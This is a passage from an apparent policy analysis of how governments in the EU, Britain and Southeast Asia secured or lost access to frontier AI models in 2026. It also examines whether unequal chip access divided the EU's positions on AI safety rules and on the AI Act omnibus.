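By mid-July the scheme looked less voluntary. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the government had to approve the partners in Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. CNBC relied on two anonymous sources, and the White House said participation was voluntary. But the report is consistent with what OpenAI said in June about sharing the names of its first users with the government.

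If the report is right, a European power company now had to satisfy both Anthropic and the US government, and only Anthropic had published anything about its conditions. European governments also had a new reason to lobby Washington directly. Access to frontier models came up around the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, although Stanciuc expected it to barely feature in the official programme.

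### ENISA gets in, and Britain is nearly shut out

On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that the agency already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received GPT-6 Astra. ENISA was by then testing both new models, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It got access to Mythos 5 three months after the model's first users, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported, and five months after Anthropic announced the Preview. The June order explains part of the delay, and the negotiations over secure access may explain some of the rest.

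This time the EU negotiated as a bloc. Several members had demanded access in the spring, but it was the Commission's talks that secured access for ENISA, an agency that serves all 27 countries. Poland can learn as much from ENISA's warnings as France can. There is no sign that any government offered Washington or Anthropic looser AI rules to get ahead of its neighbours, though members may have bargained in private. Companies in the seven early countries could also pursue their own access without involving a ministry.

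Britain had the best access of any foreign government, but that access proved insecure. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to stop sharing unreleased models with the AI Security Institute, and had then withdrawn the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' summary, noted that the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately commented, so the story rests on one newspaper. If it is accurate, Washington had been willing to cut off a testing body that had published joint work with US government experts as recently as July.

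### What a regulator cannot check without the model

The June dispute illustrates why testing access matters. Anthropic maintained that the bypass was minor, while the US government treated it as a threat to national security. American testers could run the technique and judge it themselves. A European authority without access to Mythos could test Fable only as an ordinary customer, and after 12 June it could not test either model. It had to rely on the word of either Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, or the US government, which gave no public reasons.

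A regulator without access to frontier models can rely on evaluations by an ally that has it. Britain publishes some of its results, and evaluations are expensive to repeat. But the ally chooses which models and dangers to examine, its agreements with developers may prevent it from sharing details, and it can lose access too. If Britain's institute had been unable to examine new models before release, every government that relies on its findings would have learned less.

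The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* of 7 July 2026 acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The Commission wants to establish an EU evaluation capacity in 2027. It also planned a secure platform for late 2026, where public bodies and infrastructure operators could try AI on cybersecurity tasks. Participants would need their own access to the models, so the platform would be of little help to a company that had been unable to get access to Mythos.

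The plan also promised a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026, which would set criteria for which European organisations should get advanced models and how. It would describe what the EU should do if a company or a foreign government withdrew access, and the Commission would look into buying access jointly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* warns that developers may face several inconsistent access and evaluation procedures if governments act separately. That is an argument for one European procedure over 27 national ones. But the Blueprint is guidance that imposes no duty on developers, and it cannot bind the US government.

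### Negotiated guarantees

Two works from the summer of 2026 examine what countries without a frontier developer can do. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, by a group of experts writing in a personal capacity, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. It considers both foreign and European models but concentrates on securing access to foreign ones, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

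Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments ask for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exceptions for allies and some remedy if the supplier breaks its commitments. They compare these terms to the assurances countries seek for energy and defence supplies. Such terms would have helped in June, because a bank with even a week's notice could have moved its work to another model.

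Advance notice is also the promise a supplier is most likely to break, since a government that believes an attack is under way will not wait a week. Washington could make a narrower, more credible promise to keep named testers and defenders, such as ENISA and Britain's institute, connected while it cuts off ordinary customers. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest something similar to the supplier states, and the exemptions of 26 June show that the Commerce Department can write such exceptions.

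Washington may also change its mind after making a promise, as it did when it cancelled Romania's visa waiver, so the buyer needs something to withhold in return. In the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, experts advise the EU to assess its leverage across the whole AI industry. The obvious thing to withhold is ASML's chipmaking machines, but the Dutch government licenses their export and would have to take the risk. It has less reason to risk a dispute on Bulgaria's behalf because Dutch organisations were already among the early partners in Glasswing.

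Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to negotiate alone or in coalitions. The choice matters a great deal inside a bloc, because separate deals could divide its members. A separate access guarantee for Germany would satisfy one of the EU members best able to win a common guarantee, much as the 2008 visa deals satisfied the Czechs and others. The United States could also seek different concessions from each country. The United Arab Emirates, for example, obtained its AI partnership with the United States by accepting limits on cooperation with China. A bloc-wide guarantee would avoid these divisions, though the United States could still ask the whole EU for looser digital rules in exchange.

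### Pooled regional capability

The Commission wants Europe to have its own frontier models. In its July plan, it estimates that building them would require hundreds of billions of euros and argues that not building them may cost even more, and that this cost will grow every year. This argument depends on a European project getting close to the frontier and staying there. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that any state outside the United States and China is on course to do so. The EU's four or five planned gigafactories would together have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American installation with about 550,000. Europe would also have to import the chips and pay roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity.

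More modest goals are affordable. These are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates for a country that starts with little.

| Capability | Approximate cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that run models for government and infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdraws its model |
| An open model adapted to a national language | Under $10 million per model | Developers neglect small markets |
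| Staff and facilities for testing models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The government cannot judge what a model can do |

Testing is the best task for regulators to pool. If a good laboratory costs $30 million a year, one for each of the 27 EU members would cost $810 million, while a single shared laboratory would cost them an average of about $1.1 million each. Small countries would gain most, and every regulator would work from the same results, which should make it easier to apply common rules evenly. ASEAN could also pool testing through its voluntary AI Safety Network if its members agreed to pay for it.

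A laboratory cannot test a closed model that it doesn't have. Pooling resources saves money and makes Europe a more useful partner for developers, who might value a second opinion from skilled testers, but Americans would still decide whether to hand over the model. Even a data centre is less independent than it looks. In the Center for a New American Security's Sovereign AI Index, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

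### Open-weight models as a fallback

To guard against losing access, Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries. Using two American suppliers would have given little protection in June, when the US government restricted Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise keeping an open-weight model in reserve. The organisation should store the model's parameters itself, own or rent enough computing power nearby to run it, and practise switching to it.

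The hardware to run one copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is affordable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 advanced chips, which would cost about $2.2 million at $35,000 each, excluding the building and electricity. Serving a whole civil service would take many more chips. In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, a local buyer would also need an American licence for the chips under the November 2026 rule.

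How well Kimi K3 can replace the closed frontier models depends on the task. Sorting security alerts or reviewing ordinary code does not require a frontier model. On the hardest security work, though, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models in July. In one exercise from the joint British and American tests, models had to develop attacks on 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models six or seven times. A defender with only the open model would probably miss flaws that an attacker with a better one could find.

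A regulator with its own computing power can also test an open-weight model as often as it likes, with the safeguards removed. It still can't tell from those tests whether the next model like Mythos is safe, because that model's safeguards and abilities differ from the open-weight model's.

The fallback depends on politics in Washington as well as in Beijing. In July 2026 there were reports that Washington might restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models. An association of start-ups wrote to the administration in protest on 22 July, and two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defence of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it, and both were arguing the opposite in Washington that week, according to an Axios report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. American restrictions could reach European companies through American cloud services, which is one reason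 for Europe to keep its own copies of the models.

Critics of the June order expected it to drive foreign customers to other suppliers. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, wrote that European and Asian buyers were already looking for steadier ones, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicted that many would choose Chinese models. Neither piece distinguishes between members of the same bloc. If companies in the well-connected countries stayed with American models while the rest moved to Chinese ones, national regulators would gain experience with different systems and dangers. They might then find it harder to agree on what a common safety rule should require, even if they all still wanted one.

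## Whether safety rules have divided along the lines of access

The January 2025 chip rule placed ten EU members in its top group and seventeen in its middle group. If unequal access divides a bloc over safety, the middle group should have asked for weaker AI rules more often than the top group, or enforced the rules more slowly. Governments had to state what they wanted when the EU reopened the AI Act in November 2025, and the Act required each of them to name enforcement authorities by August 2025. The records of both processes can be sorted by chip group. Because the chip cap never took effect, any difference between the groups would reflect the ranking itself or the fear of another one, not a shortage of chips.

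### What the EU changed in the AI Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. (An omnibus is a law that amends several others.) Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and the Council did so on 29 June. The omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The new dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

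| Provision | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for providers to mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
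| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | December 2026 |

The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once technical standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

The omnibus also loosened some duties permanently. Companies now only have to promote understanding of AI among staff who work with it, rather than ensure it, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs analysis *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*. Developers of any AI system, not just high-risk ones, may now use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, to look for bias. Machinery no longer falls directly under the Act, although the Commission can write AI safety requirements into machinery law.

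These changes and their deadlines are the same for all 27 members, so the omnibus weakened the common rules without making them differ between countries. It may also make enforcement more uniform, because the AI Office now supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities still supervise some of those systems, including the ones that police, border guards, courts and financial institutions use. The European Commission estimated that moving supervision to the AI Office would require 53 full-time staff in Brussels, and planned to reassign 15 of them from other work.

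### What governments asked for

Poland was in the middle chip group and Denmark in the top one, yet PISM names both as governments that favour deregulation. Each held the Council presidency for half of 2025, which may be why their views were so visible. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation* reports that on 6 June 2025 the Polish state secretary for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to pause or postpone parts of the AI Act. By then Washington had dropped the chip cap, so Poland no longer needed to win an exemption, though it could still have resented its ranking.

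Governments in the top group soon made similar requests. Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson called for a pause later in June, and in November France and Germany jointly proposed a twelve-month delay for the high-risk rules.

The national delegations detailed their positions in a 226-page working document dated 11 February 2026. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes the views of these members, sorted here by chip group.

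| Question | Position | Top group | Middle group |
|---|---|---|---|
| When high-risk duties start | Keep the original timetable | Denmark, Finland, Germany | Bulgaria |
| | December 2027 for all | None named | Greece |
| | August 2028 | None named | Czech Republic |
| | Fixed dates, possibly later fines | None named | Austria |
| Using sensitive data to find bias | Accept the Commission's text | Sweden | None named |
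| | Add safeguards or clearer limits | None named | Austria, Latvia, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal |
| Registering systems that their makers consider not high-risk | Abolish the duty | France | None named |
| Ensuring that staff understand AI | Shift part of the duty to governments and the Commission | None named | Austria, Bulgaria, Poland |
| | Leave it mainly with companies | Belgium, France, Spain | Malta |

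Two rows of the table tend to fit the theory's prediction. The governments that wanted to free companies from the training duty were all in the middle group, as were those that proposed changes to the timetable. The pattern reverses on sensitive data, where five middle-group members asked for more protection and only Sweden was content with less. France, in the top group, was the only government that wanted to abolish the registration duty.

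The timetable row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Germany had asked for a delay three months before it defended the "original timetable" in February, so it may have meant the timetable in the Commission's proposal rather than the one in the Act. Greece's date was earlier than the final law's deadline of August 2028 for AI built into products.

Even if both rows were clear, the numbers are very small. On staff training, Agence Europe names seven members, four of them from the middle group. Three dissenters picked at random from those seven would all come from the middle group about one time in nine. A journalist also chose which of the 27 governments to mention, presumably because their comments were interesting.

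The Council's voting rules are stronger evidence against a lower-tier revolt. The seventeen middle-group members have too small a share of the EU's population to pass a law alone, so the weaker Act also needed support from several large top-group countries. Some of those countries also had the most to gain from particular clauses. For instance, the machinery exemption mainly helps Germany and Italy, the EU's two largest machine builders.

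### Who signed up to stricter frontier rules

A much sharper difference between the groups appears in a public appeal from September 2026. Norway and Finland led it, and Singapore was among the first signatories. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders ask for three kinds of action:

- Companies should submit models to mandatory testing before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
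- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can obtain trusted evaluations.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross an agreed threshold.

Eight EU members were on the list that the Finnish president's office published on 21 September. Six were from the top chip group (Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain), or 60% of that group, and two were from the middle group (Estonia and Latvia), or 12%. If the eight had been drawn at random from the 27 members, six or more would have come from the top group only about 1.4% of the time.

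The Paris declaration of 9 November looks similar. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for test methods and non-sensitive results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists three EU members among the first governments to sign: Finland, France and the Netherlands. All three were in the top group.

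So chance is a poor explanation for the signatures, but the same divide existed before the chip tiers. In November 2023, fourteen months before the chip rule, six EU members signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. They were France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, and the United States later put all of them in its top group. Britain chose whom to invite, so the list reflects diplomatic standing as much as conviction. Standing probably helps explain the pattern in 2026 too. Richer western members with large technology industries and long ties to Washington were more likely both to get good chip access and to have officials working on frontier AI.

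A missing signature is also weak evidence of opposition. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call, which remained open to others. France had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), but it backed the Paris text seven weeks later. Estonia and Latvia probably signed partly because they already work closely with the organisers. The Nordic and Baltic countries have a joint programme on digital policy, and its EU members are split evenly between the chip groups. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs the programme in 2027. The countries' ministers also adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty, which addresses overreliance on a few providers (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*). At least in that region, members of both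 chip groups are responding to dependence together.

### How quickly members named their enforcers

By early 2026, half a year after the deadline, nine of the 27 members had officially designated their national AI authorities. Ten more had drafts or proposals, and eight had announced nothing formal. These figures come from *Building a centralised national AI authority* (interface, 2026), a paper from a Berlin research institute that draws on a tracker by a privacy professionals' association. Both these figures and the March count of eight contact points predate the omnibus, and some of the ten may have designated theirs since.

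Denmark, Ireland and Italy had named their authorities by the end of September 2025, and Finland's law took effect in January 2026. If those four are the only top-group members among the nine, 40% of the top group had designated authorities, compared with 29% of the middle group, including Lithuania and Hungary. Two more designations in the middle group would have closed that gap. If nine designations were spread at random over the EU, the top group would get four or more about 44% of the time, so this difference is no evidence of a divide. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the top group had six or more of the nine, which would happen at random about 3% of the time.

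The number of supervisory bodies each government chose does not follow the chip groups either. Germany and Hungary, from different groups, each chose two, and Ireland and Latvia, also from different groups, each chose thirteen. France, in the top group, was still planning a system that would involve fourteen.

Poland's delay has a well-documented domestic cause. Its digital ministry wanted a new, independent regulator with 100 staff by 2027. The finance ministry objected to the cost and suggested housing the regulator in the telecoms office. A compromise in February 2026 kept the new regulator, but the digital ministry would supply its staff and run its budget, and the projected ten-year cost fell from about €105 million to €65 million. Króliński (2026), in *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, points out that the regulator would depend on a ministry whose policy area it is supposed to oversee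 independently. That could make enforcement more lenient in Poland than elsewhere in the EU, and a researcher who looked only at Poland's place in the chip ranking might attribute the difference to the ranking instead of the budget dispute.

Spain, by contrast, set up a dedicated agency in 2023, before the AI Act had passed. EU members were therefore already taking different approaches before the United States placed them in different access tiers. They had also differed in their approaches to the voluntary 5G toolbox.

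Counting authorities measures how prepared members are. How those authorities treat companies would be a better test, but the omnibus has delayed it. National regulators have no high-risk duties to enforce on a hiring tool until December 2027, so for another year members of either chip group will have little chance to be strict or lenient in the area where they have the most freedom to differ.

### Other reasons for a weaker Act

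The omnibus did weaken the Act, and an American threat to the whole bloc's chip supply could have contributed even if the tiers did not. But Europe's campaign to simplify its rules began earlier. In October 2024 EU leaders called for action on two reports about Europe's economic problems, by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. On 8 November 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and the chip rule was two months away, the leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in the Budapest Declaration. The Commission has since proposed ten omnibus packages, and chip access cannot explain why they cover subjects such as farming, chemicals and sustainability reporting.

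Worries about competitiveness made governments willing to reopen the AI Act, but late technical standards better explain why they postponed the high-risk duties in particular. A standard turns a legal duty, such as the duty to make a system sufficiently accurate, into tests a company can run. The European standards bodies had not finished theirs, so companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. The Commission gave this as a reason for its proposal, along with missing guidance and delays in naming national authorities. Members in both chip groups had contributed to the slow enforcement that was used to justify a weaker timetable.

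A missing standard is no reason to soften a duty permanently, so lobbying is a likelier cause of the permanent changes. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, found that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels had risen by more than a third in two years, to €151 million a year. PISM, which cites this finding, thinks the largest American providers benefit most from the delays. But European companies lobbied too. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty of them, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Lobbying by companies in the countries with the best chip access would tend to push those governments towards weaker rules, the opposite of the tier theory's prediction.

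PISM also attributes the omnibus to pressure from Washington. The timing makes that plausible, since the Commission published its proposal less than three months after President Trump's August 2025 threat to restrict chip exports over digital rules. In the earlier worked model, pressure on a whole bloc could weaken its rules modestly, as the omnibus does.

The omnibus does not fit that story well. An American government bargaining for its leading developers would have wanted relief from the duties on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU instead kept August 2026 as the start date for the AI Office's powers over those models, expanded what the office supervises, and used the new powers on both companies within months. The clearest American offer of a trade also involved tariffs, not chips. In November 2025, days after the Commission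 proposed the omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

American pressure probably made European governments more willing to accept the simplification they were already planning. Showing that access to chips played a bigger role would require direct evidence, such as a negotiating record in which a government or the Commission gave access as its reason. The Commission's published reasons do not mention access, but a government that had yielded to a threat would be unlikely to say so publicly.

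### When strict rules reduce access

Strict rules can also reduce access, if developers hold products back from places that have them. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The licence for the version it published that September excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. Apple postponed its AI features for European iPhones the same year, citing EU competition law. A researcher who compared regions in 2024 would have found strict rules and poor access together in Europe, and might have wrongly concluded that poor access had led to the strict rules.

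Meta's and Apple's decisions to withhold products from the EU cannot explain differences between its members, since both companies treated the EU as one territory. The decisions could help explain why the shared rules were diluted, because every government saw its citizens miss the same products. Companies that lobby against regulation also have an incentive to exaggerate its role in such decisions. Neither decision concerned chips.

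One member, Italy, did lose access alone. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The company restored the service after adding privacy notices and a way for users to object. Italy lost access because its regulator enforced a shared law more strictly than its neighbours did, and Italy conceded little to get the service back. Less than two years later, the United States still ranked Italy among its most trusted chip customers.

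The June shutdown of Anthropic's newest models was the most serious interruption of 2026. It had little to do with European rules, since customers in countries without any AI law also lost access.

### Southeast Asia

ASEAN had less to weaken, because its AI guide was voluntary from the start. No member has withdrawn from the guide or publicly asked to dilute it. Cooperation has increased somewhat. Singapore chairs the ASEAN working group on AI governance, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in early 2026 that members were exploring practical tools for safety testing (*Closing remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*). The November licence rule is too recent to have prompted a revised guide.

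National laws do not divide by chip access either. Vietnam, which faced restrictions under both American chip rules, has a binding AI law, while Singapore and Malaysia rely on voluntary frameworks. Vietnam is only one case, but its law is some evidence that poor access does not reliably lead governments to relax their rules.

Singapore is looking for partners outside the bloc. It was the only ASEAN member among the first signatories of the September call. Its AI safety institute and South Korea's jointly tested whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks, as described in Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026). In October the government signed a memorandum with Anthropic for technical exchanges on safety.

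Norway and Finland held a follow-up meeting by video on 28 October with the European Commission and other governments. At the meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) quotes him as arguing that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although the businesses and governments that use the models see failures too. Countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what to record, then try out secure ways to exchange reports, including reports of harmless failures that no law requires anyone to disclose.

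Sharing incident reports would fill a gap for a country without its own frontier developer. Singapore cannot make Anthropic or OpenAI hand over an unreleased model, but it can collect reports of AI failures from its own banks and hospitals and exchange them for other countries' reports. In Kölliker's theory, a benefit of this kind tends to draw in reluctant countries. Wong wanted participation to be voluntary, with small groups of interested countries from different regions taking the lead. Norway and Finland promised only talks among experts. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and that their joint statement did not mention accepting the pilot.

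Singapore signed the call eight weeks before Washington announced the chip rule, so the rule cannot have started this search. Worry about access may have played some part. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (Teo, 2026), given in May, the minister warned that countries were coming to rely on systems they could not fully inspect, and might not know how access to them was decided. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that, after the rule was announced, Teo spoke of a "coalition of the willing" on incident reporting and cited the talks with Norway and Finland.

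Singapore has kept its role in ASEAN while doing this, and could share a working set of incident categories with its neighbours. The risk is that Singapore, ASEAN's most capable regulator, learns of failures through a group that Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam have not joined. Those three would then have the same voluntary guide as Singapore but much less information to help them apply it.
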